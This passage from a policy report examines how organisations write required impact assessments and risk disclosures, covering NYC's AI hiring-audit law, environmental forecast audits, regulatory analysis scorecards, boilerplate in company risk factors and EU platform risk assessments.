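Public audits remained rare after the first few months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit made public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports.

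The city relied on complaints to find out who was missing, but a candidate who never learns that software scored the application won't know to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

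The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. That could make a difference, because officials would see how much weight recruiters give to a score. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the department also had more money, more staff and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The firm advised companies to list the hiring software they use, which many would have needed to do in 2023 to know whether the law applied.

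### Narrowing the exit

The triggers in NEPA, the federalism order and the New York law depend on words such as "significant", "sufficient" and "substantially", and the organisation that would have to do the work is the first to interpret them. A threshold that outsiders can check leaves the organisation less room for interpretation. Laws on frontier AI partly rely on such thresholds, set in computing power and revenue. However, *Null Compliance* cites extensive research showing that measurements become less reliable once decisions depend on them, especially close to the cut-off, so some firms will probably arrange to stay just below any threshold. A small but dangerous project may also fall below it. Even so, a regulator can prove that a firm misreported a figure much more easily than that it interpreted "substantially" too generously.

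A numerical threshold alone probably wouldn't work for NEPA, because damage to salmon and damage to wetlands have no common unit. Where the duty to assess has to depend on judgement, the law can at least require a public register of the exemptions that organisations claim. New York has no central collection of completed audits, and no list of the employers that decided they didn't need one. With such a list, the researchers could have started to separate exempt employers from those breaking the law. The register would have to leave out trivial cases such as personnel decisions, which would otherwise make the important exemptions hard to find. The Department of Energy similarly records only its less routine exclusions.

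The entries also need to include reasons. An opponent can contest the explanation in a NEPA finding of no significant impact, but nearly all of the 3,016 statements under the federalism order contained nothing to contest. A duty to give reasons must therefore require facts about the particular case. New York could require an employer that claims an exemption to name its software and describe what recruiters do with the scores. This would cost far less than an audit, and if the description were false, the city would have a specific claim to investigate.

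## How complete and how accurate the assessments are

Even when an organisation writes a required assessment, it may leave out matters that the rules require, such as alternatives to the project, or make forecasts that turn out wrong. Researchers can check completeness as soon as the assessment is published by comparing it with a list of requirements. Checking accuracy takes years, because it can't be done until the project has been built and its effects measured.

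An assessment can cover a required topic and still be badly wrong about it. In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule on inspecting catfish processing plants and estimated how many illnesses it would prevent. The estimate assumed that catfish carry salmonella as often as chickens do. The economist Jerry Ellig (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, pointed out that this meant the rule would prevent more salmonella illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish. The department's own risk assessment had found only one outbreak in 20 years that might have come from the fish.

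### Audits of environmental forecasts

Researchers audit environmental forecasts by listing the predictions in an old environmental statement and finding out what happened after construction. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covers 28 British projects that had received planning permission. Researchers visited sites, interviewed people and searched documents to check 865 predictions, about 31 per project.

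| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 | Share of the 488 that the auditors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% | 79% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% | 21% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% | – |

Of the predictions that could be checked, 79% were right (78.5% before the auditors rounded it). That respectable record counts against the idea that environmental statements are mostly wrong. It does not directly measure the accuracy of the other 377 predictions, which may well have been worse, because forecasters who are unsure of an effect have good reason to describe it too vaguely for anyone to check easily.

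The 44% is the share of all 865 predictions that the auditors could confirm. A planning officer reading the statements had to rely on all 865, without knowing which would later prove right. But the 44% counts all 377 uncheckable predictions as failures, and some of them may have been right. The true accuracy rate could be anywhere from 44%, if all 377 were wrong, to 88% (760 of 865), if all were right. More careful auditing would not narrow this range much if the statements were too vague to check or nobody had collected the data.

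An auditable prediction is a forecast precise enough, and followed by enough data, for someone to mark it right or wrong later. For the irrigation dam, "salmon numbers may decline" is not auditable because almost any outcome would fit it. "The dam will cut the number of adult salmon passing the site each autumn by 10% to 20% within five years" is auditable, provided that someone counts the fish before and after construction. The British auditors mainly blamed missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and the time that effects take to appear. Better drafting would fix only the wording. Counting salmon costs money and has to start before construction. A 50-year forecast needs intermediate figures if anyone is to check it while the people who relied on it are still in their jobs.

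The British auditors found only six effects that the statements had failed to predict. This is encouraging, though unpredicted effects are probably the hardest to find afterwards, because nobody monitors them. Neighbours will tell an interviewer about unexpected noise, but they may not notice a slow change in the groundwater.

Vague wording can make forecasts look more accurate than they are, as an American audit published in 1987 shows. It covered 239 forecast impacts from 29 environmental impact statements, chosen as a representative cross-section. Relatively few forecasts were inaccurate, and even fewer impacts came as a surprise. However, only 30% of the impacts were close to their forecasts without any qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecasts were so vague. The British auditors would probably have put many of these among the predictions they couldn't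 check, so the low American error rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

An Australian national audit published in 1991 covered only important predictions with numbers that could be tested. It measured how close each prediction came to the actual impact and found an average accuracy of 44%, with a standard error of five percentage points. The match with the British 44% is a coincidence, since the British figure counts predictions rather than measuring closeness. The Australian forecasts were least accurate where the harm turned out greater than expected, which is worrying for anyone relying on a forecast to avoid damage. Their average accuracy was 33% in those cases, against 53% where the harm was as expected or milder.

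The British and Australian results conflict less than they seem to. Forecasters can correctly predict a modest rise in traffic and still be very wrong about the number of lorries. The British category also included "nearly accurate" predictions, which gave the auditors some latitude. Both audits suggest that environmental forecasters usually knew what kinds of effect to expect, but the Australian one suggests that they were much worse at estimating the size of those effects.

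Counting accurate predictions also has two limitations that are hard to remove. It gives trivial and crucial predictions the same weight, so a statement that is right about dust, noise and parking but wrong about the salmon would score 75%. It can also penalise an assessment for being useful. If a forecast of heavy salmon losses persuades a company to add a bypass to its weir, an auditor who later compares the forecast with the actual losses would mark it wrong. All three audits are decades old, and forecasting methods have presumably improved since, but auditors still need precisely worded predictions and later measurements.

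### Predicted and actual costs of rules

Regulatory impact analyses (RIAs) also contain forecasts, and researchers have checked the cost forecasts most often. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000). Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. For the other 11, the estimate was about right or the evidence was inconclusive.

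Rules seem to cost less than agencies expect, partly because fewer plants than expected make the required changes. The lower costs are therefore not entirely good news for supporters of regulation. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to fit a filter costing $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. The filter does cost $200,000, but only 50 factories fit one, because the others were already clean or ignored the rule. The total cost is $10 million, half the forecast, although the agency got the price right. The rule also removes much less pollution than the agency promised. Industry likewise spent far less than expected on a 1976 US standard for coke ovens, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply.

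Harrington and colleagues found little of this bias in unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, for the two main federal regulators in their sample. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. The agencies had expected some rules to remove more pollution than they did, so the forecast benefits of those rules were probably too high as well.

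Innovation explains other errors. The EPA's forecasts for a programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations assumed that the cleaning equipment would remove 80% to 85% of the gas, but it typically removed about 95%. People also adapt in simpler ways. Before US regulators set a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle, an estimate suggested that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but they changed their practices and destroyed three.

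The way agencies consult the public may push their cost estimates upwards, because the companies that will pay for a rule have a stronger reason to object to an underestimate than anyone has to correct an overestimate. Agencies also get much of their data from those companies, and a high estimate is safer if the rule ends up in court.

These results don't describe regulation as a whole. For an earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson consulted more than 50 experts and kept the rules for which someone had already made a detailed estimate of actual costs, 25 in all. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated range or, when the forecast was a single figure, within 25% of it. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules are a tiny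 fraction of all regulation. Regulators had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight, so a sample with fewer of them might have shown less overestimation.

Other reviewers found the same tendency, and in each of ten surveys of such comparisons, most cost estimates were too high. But the surveys aren't ten independent confirmations. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, warned that early reviews drew on small and often overlapping sets of rules, and that some used rough substitutes for actual costs.

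Fraas and colleagues, two of whom worked at the EPA, reviewed only 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. Companies complied with ten of the 13 rules in ways the agency had not expected. The EPA expected most car factories to meet a limit on paint fumes by adding expensive equipment to capture them, but manufacturers mostly changed the paint instead. For a programme on nitrogen oxides from power stations, the agency expected one technology to provide two-thirds of the new pollution control capacity, but it provided less than a tenth.

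At least one of these surprises raised costs. The EPA expected fuel producers to make large volumes of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but the industry never managed it, so other fuels had to fill the gap at a higher cost. Across the 13 rules, the evidence suggested that the agency had overestimated unit costs for four, at least for some affected companies, and underestimated them for two. Total costs were even harder to judge, and the studies supported a conclusion for only three rules. Two probably cost less than forecast, and the third cost about as much as forecast in its first years. The reviewers declined to say whether the EPA generally forecasts too high or too low, which seems right on this evidence.

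Eleven of the 28 studies concerned the same sulphur dioxide programme. Researchers return to it because power stations must already report detailed data on each plant to federal agencies. Strawberry farms and small waterworks report nothing comparable, so the reviewers had to rely on partial figures for them. Whether anyone can check a forecast therefore depends heavily on data that other laws require. Fraas and colleagues recommended that agencies plan the later study when they adopt a rule, including what to measure, which methods to use and what data to collect.

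### What regulatory analyses leave out

In the late 1990s, US agencies almost never wrote the federalism assessments they were required to write. They did write regulatory impact analyses (RIAs) for nearly all major rules, but were less consistent in meeting the requirements for what an RIA should contain. *Assessing regulatory impact analyses* (Robert Hahn and co-authors, 2000) examined 48 major environmental, health and safety rules from April 1996 to July 1999. It used a checklist based on Executive Order 12866 and the White House guidance, and a reader could answer nearly all the items without much judgement.

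Agencies calculated net benefits (benefits minus costs, in dollars) for only 29% of the rules. They did not discuss any alternatives for 27%, and they gave both costs and benefits of alternatives for just 31%. Only 56% of the rules had an executive summary. Under the order, agencies should quantify costs and benefits "to the extent feasible", so a missing number isn't automatically a breach. Leaving out alternatives is harder to excuse, since an agency could satisfy that checklist item merely by mentioning one.

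The largest later scorecard is the Regulatory Report Card from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. It covers all 130 economically significant rules proposed by executive agencies from 2008 to 2013 that required or prohibited actions by people or companies. The project left most spending rules out of its main results because agencies' analyses of those rules were much worse. The 130 rules probably had the largest economic effects, but they made up less than 1% of all the rules that agencies proposed in those years.

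Two trained evaluators read each proposal and its analysis. They awarded up to five points for each of four tasks: showing that a problem exists, comparing alternatives, demonstrating benefits and estimating costs. The average total was 10.7 out of 20, the highest was 18 and the lowest was 2. Agencies did best on demonstrating benefits, with an average of 3.2 out of 5, and worst on showing that a problem exists, with 2.2.

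The weakness is clearer when Ellig breaks the tasks into smaller questions. In the table below, "thorough" means a score of 4 or 5, and "little or nothing" means 0 or 1.

| What the analysis should contain | Thorough | Little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the problem exists and what causes it | 17 of 130 | 62 of 130 |
| Uncertainty about the problem | 7 | 69 |
| A wide range of alternatives | 25 | 34 |
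| Net benefits of the alternatives | 39 | 44 |
| The outcomes the rule is meant to achieve | 99 | 2 |
| Evidence that the rule will achieve them | 29 | 26 |
| Spending needed to comply | 73 | 1 |
| Effects on prices | 31 | 53 |
| Costs from changes in people's behaviour | 15 | 54 |

Agencies nearly always stated a goal and estimated the cost of compliance, but they were much less likely to show that the rule would work. When the Department of Justice proposed standards to reduce rape in prisons in 2011, its analysis documented how terrible the problem was and put a large monetary value on it. The analysis then relied on practices recommended by an advisory commission, with little or no evidence that they had reduced rape in prisons that used them. The standards may have been sensible, but the analysis gave prisoners and taxpayers little basis for judging whether the standards would make prisons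 safer.

Ellig and McLaughlin, in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, found a similar gap in OSHA's analysis of its proposed rule on cranes at building sites. OSHA identified the accidents it wanted to prevent and explained how to measure them. But to explain how the rule would prevent them, it mostly referred readers to its own unspecified analysis.

Almost no agency made plans for checking its forecasts. Of the 108 rules the evaluators scored on this point, only one came with a reasonably complete framework for studying its results later. Many agencies had suitable data or could have turned their estimates into targets, so cost doesn't always explain the omission. Without such plans, the predictions weren't auditable in the sense used in the environmental audits.

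The scorecards can't establish whether agencies have improved, because they used different samples and scoring methods. Ellig and McLaughlin thought that the 2008 analyses did somewhat better than earlier scorecards had suggested. But the Mercatus Center's *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a short summary of the full 2008 to 2013 results, describes those results as typically less favourable than earlier findings, because the evaluators judged quality in more depth.

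The White House's reports to Congress provide a simpler measure. Lisa Robinson noted in The Regulatory Review that they suggest agencies analyse both benefits and costs for only about half of the major rules that require it each year. Agencies also largely ignore the instruction to show who gains and who loses. The report issued in early 2025 covered the 2022–23 fiscal year, so it excludes analyses written since President Trump returned to office. Robinson expected those later analyses to contain even fewer estimates of benefits, because the new orders emphasise cutting costs and the agencies have lost staff.

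Tax rules escaped most of this system for decades. Under a 1983 agreement with the White House, the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sent OIRA only 56 rules in almost 40 years. A new agreement in 2018 required them to analyse significant tax rules and submit them for review, but the Biden administration ended that review in 2023. Dooling and Hickman (2025), in *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations*, set out how they would score tax rules from 2016 to mid-2023. They did not yet report scores, but expected that rules from before the 2018 agreement would "undoubtedly fail" under strict marking.

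They also planned to grade tax rules more leniently on one Report Card criterion, evidence of a market failure or another systemic problem, because it makes little sense for a rule that merely defines taxable income. They would still ask what such a rule was for, since a definition can change what people buy or build. A more recent audit, GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), covered January 2017 to March 2026, when the Treasury and the IRS proposed 236 tax regulations and completed 231. GAO concluded that the two agencies could make their economic analysis more useful.

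### How far to trust the scorecards

An agency can score well on a checklist by mentioning a topic, however badly it handles it. An agency that lists one absurd alternative counts as having "discussed alternatives", and the catfish estimate would count as an estimate. Hahn and his co-authors accepted this limit so that other people could reproduce their results. They took the agencies' numbers as accurate and complete. They also left one important item, whether the agency had considered the most important alternatives, out of their summary because it called for too much judgement. They warned that an agency that admits to indirect costs it can't measure may look worse than one that never mentions them, even though the first agency's analysis is better.

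The Mercatus team chose graded marks largely to avoid this problem, but these depend on opinion. The team replied that subjective marks need not be arbitrary. Its evaluators trained together, marked some of the same analyses, and discussed large differences until they agreed. According to The Regulatory Review's *A New Measure of the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, the evaluators came to include economics professors from several universities, and the team published its notes on every score. Ellig found no sign that scores depended on whether the markers were two senior scholars or one scholar and an assistant.

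Those checks show that the evaluators were consistent, but people who train together can make the same mistakes. The evaluators also didn't verify the data behind the analyses. Ellig and McLaughlin acknowledged that an EPA air pollution analysis had scored fairly well on uncertainty, even though a specialist had documented significant shortcomings in how the agency handles it in such analyses. They concluded that a low score reliably identifies a poor analysis, but that a poor analysis can also score well. If so, the average of 10.7 may overstate the quality of the analyses.

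The scale can also make the results sound worse than they are, as when Ellig and McLaughlin compared the 2008 average of 45% to an F on a student paper. A 3 out of 5 means a reasonably thorough analysis of some aspects, and a 5 requires work that other agencies could copy. The average of 10.7 out of 20 is about 2.7 per task, so a typical analysis had some real content but large gaps.

Critics can also object that the scorers wanted the agencies to fail. The Mercatus Center is generally sceptical of regulation, and a finding that agencies don't know whether their rules work is useful to people who want fewer rules. The scorers' best answer is that they took their criteria from an order signed by a Democratic president and the official guidance for carrying it out. They scored the agencies' analysis, not the merits of the rules, so a good rule with poor analysis could score badly. They also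 published the score for each criterion, so anyone who disliked their equal weighting could apply a different one.

This answer is fairly convincing about the omissions, particularly since the White House's reports also show that many analyses lack basic estimates. It is less convincing about what to conclude from them, because a rule whose benefits were not estimated might be worthless or excellent. Dooling and Hickman conceded that grading quality always involves judgements about what agencies ought to do, and that agencies may lack the resources to meet high standards. In *A Study To Evaluate OIRA Review of Treasury Regulations*, they also disclosed that they tend to think OIRA's review has good results, and wrote that their work must therefore stand up to scrutiny from people who disagree.

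The Mercatus evaluators scored the analysis that came with a proposed rule. Agencies sometimes fill gaps before the final version, so the scores understate what some of them eventually published. For example, the Food and Drug Administration's first analysis of a rule on animal food safety did not try to estimate benefits, while the final one put them at between $10.1 million and $138.8 million a year. There are still good reasons to judge the proposal. Ellig argued that a final analysis comes too late to influence much and tends to justify what the agency has already decided. The public also needs the figures while it can still comment.

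A scorecard cannot show what a rule would have looked like without its analysis. If an economist persuades an agency to drop a bad idea early, the idea never becomes a proposal and nobody scores it. Ellig and McLaughlin accepted that economists may influence decisions without leaving a trace in the published documents. They also recognised that an agency may instead decide first and then write an analysis to support its choice.

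A simple comparison of tax rules from before and after 2018 doesn't get round this difficulty. The requirement to analyse the rules began that year, and the review that went with it ended in 2023. Brookings' *How OIRA should review Treasury tax regulations* reported delays and extra work under the 2018 agreement, and little evidence that the rules had improved. But the Treasury was also writing rules for the large tax law of 2017 at the time, so its rules before and after the agreement dealt with different problems, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of the new law.

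## Why risk statements become boilerplate

A battery company buys a vital component from a single factory in a port that often floods. An engineer drafting the company's yearly list of risks writes that a flood there would stop production within three weeks. The company's lawyer objects that competitors will read this, and that shareholders could sue if production stops after one week instead. So the company publishes only that it relies on suppliers whose problems could harm its business, which is true of almost any manufacturer.

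Whoever writes next year's risk statement will probably start from this year's wording, because nobody complained about it. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) describes cutting and pasting from the previous filing and then revising as ordinary practice for managers and lawyers. Outside advisers spread the same wording between companies. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier, McMullin and Treu that the firm keeps a database of companies' risk disclosures to help clients write their own (draft of *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, 2018). The firm also stores regulators' complaints to estimate how likely a client's text is to attract one. Such templates favour covering every risk over describing each one precisely, because a missing risk is easier to spot than a vague one.

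### Theories of paper compliance

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures help with the work. Following these procedures strictly would often interfere with the work, so organisations "decouple" them from what staff do and avoid close inspection. If this is right, organisations with different risks should produce similar risk statements, and their staff should rarely consult them.

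The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but did not specify how to comply. Employers set up anti-discrimination offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Over time, judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance therefore predicts that courts and regulators will gradually adopt an industry's usual wording for risk statements as their standard, making it the safest wording for companies.

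In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors tend to check an organisation's system for controlling a risk instead of the risk itself, because the system leaves records that an outsider can inspect. Organisations then put their effort into the records. Power's theory predicts that these records will be long and orderly, and will pass review even when the danger remains.

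The sociologist Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) is about plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" and thought their main use was to reassure outsiders. Planners make the disaster look manageable by treating it as a larger version of something familiar. A fantasy document can be full of figures that have no basis in experience, so Clarke's theory doesn't predict vague text.

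### The oil-spill plans in Alaska

One of Clarke's main examples is the oil spill plan for Prince William Sound. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the tanker terminal at Valdez, needed the state of Alaska to approve the plan, and state officials asked Alyeska to include a spill of 200,000 barrels. Alyeska did so, but called such a spill highly unlikely, partly because most of the tankers were American and had licensed masters or pilots. On 24 March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez*, an American tanker with a licensed master, hit a reef and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. Alyeska had planned to get equipment to a spill within about five hours, but its response barge was out of service, and the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive.

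The plan specified response times and how much oil crews would recover. But nobody had ever recovered a large share of a spill that size from open water, so Alyeska had no real basis for the amounts. Clarke thought such planners were not necessarily lying, since they may come to believe their own plans. The missing barge was a plain case of decoupling, and a surprise drill would have revealed it. A drill would have done less about the deeper problem, that the clean-up might have been impossible even with every barge in place.

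Copied text in a risk statement can be easy to recognise. BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, in force when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, listed walruses among the local wildlife, although walruses do not live there.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK Ministry of Defence commissioned one for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that had been flying for over 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work between 2002 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died.

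Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, but that the people who wrote it had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems presented the work as complete in 2004 without telling its customer that it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

The review put much of the blame on a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. People who believed this had little reason to look hard for dangers, and the safety case became paperwork. Haddon-Cave thought many other military safety cases had similar faults. They were too long, outside contractors wrote them, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft contributed too little. Auditors often checked only for compliance with the process, much as Power's theory predicts. Haddon-Cave wanted short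 "risk cases" instead, written in-house and in plain language.

Meyer and Rowan's theory also fits, since the file had so little connection with the condition of the aircraft. But accident inquiries follow failures, so they leave out safety cases that worked, such as one that led engineers to replace a pipe in time. The Nimrod and Alaskan cases therefore explain how paper compliance happens but can't establish how common it is.

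### How researchers measure boilerplate in company filings

Company filings allow a broader test, because thousands of companies must write the same section every year. Since December 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has required most listed companies to describe their most significant risks in their annual reports. It advises them to leave out risks that could apply to any company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024), nearly a third of companies still included such risks under a "general risk factors" heading in each of four years.

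*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures how specific the risk-factor text is in 14,865 annual filings from 2006 to 2011. Software counted the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, and divided the total by the number of words. The battery company's first draft would score higher than its published sentence because it included a place and a length of time. The risk-factor text averaged about five such items per 100 words, fewer than the rest of the filings. When accounting students rated a sample of the texts, their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores, so the measure is useful but rough. The score also doesn't depend on whether the figures are right, so Alyeska's plan might have scored well.

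Investors responded slightly more to specific text. The researchers measured how far each company's share price moved, up or down, in the three days around its filing, after allowing for the wider market. The average movement was 4%, and an increase of one standard deviation in specificity went with an extra 0.08 percentage points. Sums of money and dates mattered most. To check that a lasting feature of the companies didn't explain the result, the researchers applied each company's 2006 specificity score to its filings from 2001 to 2004, before the duty existed, and found no effect.

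Specific risk sections may also have helped professional analysts. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company. A wide gap between the two should mean the analyst's central forecast is more likely to be far off. In a sample of 627 company-years from this one bank, Hope and colleagues found that this held only for companies with highly specific risk sections.

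Vague warnings can make investors slow to notice real trouble. In *Risk Factor Disclosures*, Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023) studied the updates companies make to their risk sections during the year. They found that investors and analysts reacted too little to important updates that were less specific about how the risk would affect the business, and those companies' shares later did worse.

The sections still contain some information about a company's risks. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), Campbell, Chen and colleagues found that riskier companies disclosed more risks, and that companies gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. They concluded that the SEC was right to make the section compulsory.

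Companies' risk statements have a weaker record on new kinds of risk. Loughran and McDonald's *Management Disclosure of Risk Factors and COVID-19* (2020) found that companies in some of the industries the pandemic hit hardest had barely mentioned pandemics beforehand. Once it arrived, companies copied each other, roughly as Meyer and Rowan would predict. The law firm Allen Matkins described a study by four law professors of 3,000 companies' filings from 2020 to 2023, which found widespread "follow the leader" copying of the first Covid-19 warnings.

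### What lawsuits and regulators reward

US companies had a reason to disclose risks even before 2005. A 1995 law protects a company from some lawsuits over its forecasts if the forecasts come with "meaningful cautionary statements". Congress warned in its report on the law that boilerplate would not suffice.

Nelson and Pritchard compared 181 companies at high risk of being sued with 112 at low risk, from 1996 to 2010. While disclosure was voluntary, the high-risk companies wrote more about their risks, used more readable language and revised the text more each year. The median risk section among high-risk companies grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. Among low-risk companies, the median stayed at or below 600 words until the SEC made the section compulsory.

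To measure copying, the researchers split each text into overlapping three-word phrases. They then divided the number of phrases that two years' texts shared by the number that appeared in either. Identical texts score 1, and risk sections from two different companies typically score about 0.02. The median score from one year to the next was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones. Low-risk companies rewrote a great deal in 2005, but their copying soon returned to its earlier level. Companies also added text when their risk of a lawsuit rose but didn't cut any when it fell, so the sections tended to grow.

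The threat of lawsuits thus encouraged companies to write more and to keep the text up to date, but not necessarily to be precise. Cazier and colleagues examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on whether a company's warnings were adequate, and found that judges were less likely to reject vague or long warnings. Moving from a quarter to three-quarters of the way up the vagueness scale lowered the estimated probability of rejection by 13.7%, and the same step in length lowered it by 7.6%. A vague warning covers more possible problems, so it is more likely to cover the one that occurred.

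Some judges openly compared companies' warnings with wording that earlier courts had accepted. One approved a company's text because it was "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit", a federal appeals court. This fits Edelman's theory well, since common wording had become the legal test. But the statistics support the theory less firmly, because text that resembled other companies' had no clear advantage across the cases the researchers studied. Text that left out names and figures fared better in court, though the researchers warned that vague sections might have had other merits they did not measure.

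Boilerplate also has costs. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019), a law professor's study of companies selling securities, linked each additional 10% of rote text to an average loss of as much as $5 million to $6 million in the market. It also linked more boilerplate to more lawsuits. This can be consistent with the rulings, because vague text may make a company more likely to be sued but still help it in court.

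Secrecy is a simpler motive for vague risk statements, and none of the four theories really covers it. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spent more on research and development, and so had more to hide from competitors, wrote less specific risk sections.

The SEC can also ask for better text. Its staff review every listed company at least once every three years and send a comment letter if they see a problem. In a sample of 200 letters about risk factors, Cazier and colleagues found that lack of specificity was the most common complaint. Staff asked companies to add a risk in 57 letters and to remove a risk in only 7, which again encourages companies to list more risks. Companies whose wording resembled that of others in their industry were slightly less likely to get a letter. Staff specialise by industry, so they may not notice text that looks normal for that industry.

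An SEC comment letter can improve the risk disclosures of companies that never received one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that after the SEC commented on an industry leader's risk factors, other companies in the industry wrote more specifically about themselves the next year. These companies probably did more than copy the leader's corrected text, because the researchers removed much of the language common to the industry before measuring the change. The companies that became more specific were also less likely to receive a letter themselves. Since companies imitate each other's specific disclosures as well as their boilerplate, a regulator with few staff may achieve the most by criticising the company that the others watch.

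### AI as a new risk factor

AI has recently become one of the most common risks in these filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 US filings and found that the share of companies listing AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, the share rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by August 2025.

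The increase partly reflects real changes, such as criminals using AI in cyberattacks, which can hurt even companies that don't use AI. But Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025), of the law firm Jones Walker, acknowledged that lawyers draft risk factors defensively and are often influenced by what similar companies write. The disclosures therefore don't necessarily show which risks a company considers most important.

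Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read the AI passages of 50 companies closely. They found broad boilerplate in every group of companies, though they did not measure how much. The ten largest technology companies often attributed harm to other people's misuse of AI and rarely to their own part in developing it. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or people losing work to AI. Those omissions don't necessarily break any rule, because companies only have to disclose harm to others when it poses a significant risk to the company or its investors.

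Few UK listed companies describe AI risk in specific terms. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify AI passages in 9,821 of these companies' annual reports. They counted a passage as substantive if it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% of all reports did so substantively, which is about one in ten of those that mentioned it.

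That figure may be too harsh, because the researchers gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. A report with one excellent passage and three vague ones would count as vague. Also, only one person checked the model's labels, so the researchers couldn't tell how often two people would agree. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily.

### Risk assessments by large online platforms

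The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring what the AI filings leave out. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year the risks their services pose to society, such as spreading illegal content, distorting elections or harming children. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish the results.

The first large batch of reports appeared in November 2024. A coalition of civil society groups and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe reviewed them in early 2025. The reviewers complained that platforms focused too much on what users post and too little on their own design, such as the algorithms that determine what people see. Platforms also listed many safeguards but gave too little data for outsiders to judge whether they worked. This fits Power's theory well, because a list of safeguards is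 easy to audit. However, the published reports may be vaguer than the originals, because the law allows platforms to remove confidential information.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has access to the full versions and has acted on some of them. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok for failing to assess the risks before launching an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards and later made a binding commitment to withdraw them permanently.

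The Commission's case against Temu, an online marketplace, was more directly about boilerplate. In July 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. Besides the wording of the assessment, the Commission relied on a test in which shoppers bought goods from the site and found many baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules.

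## Reviewers who can reject an assessment

The European Commission challenged Temu's risk assessment after Europeans had been buying from the site for about two years. Under some laws and orders, a reviewer instead gets a draft assessment before anyone makes the decision. For example, an agency that wants to require guards on saws might write an analysis that never considers a warning label. A reviewer who can hold up the rule can send the analysis back and ask about the label. The agency can ignore a reviewer who can only comment, and even a reviewer with a veto may be too late if a minister has already announced the guards.

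There may also be too few reviewers to read everything closely, or they may answer to the same people who want the rule. Their effect also depends heavily on what they judge, since some assess only the quality of the analysis and others also assess the policy.

### OIRA's two jobs

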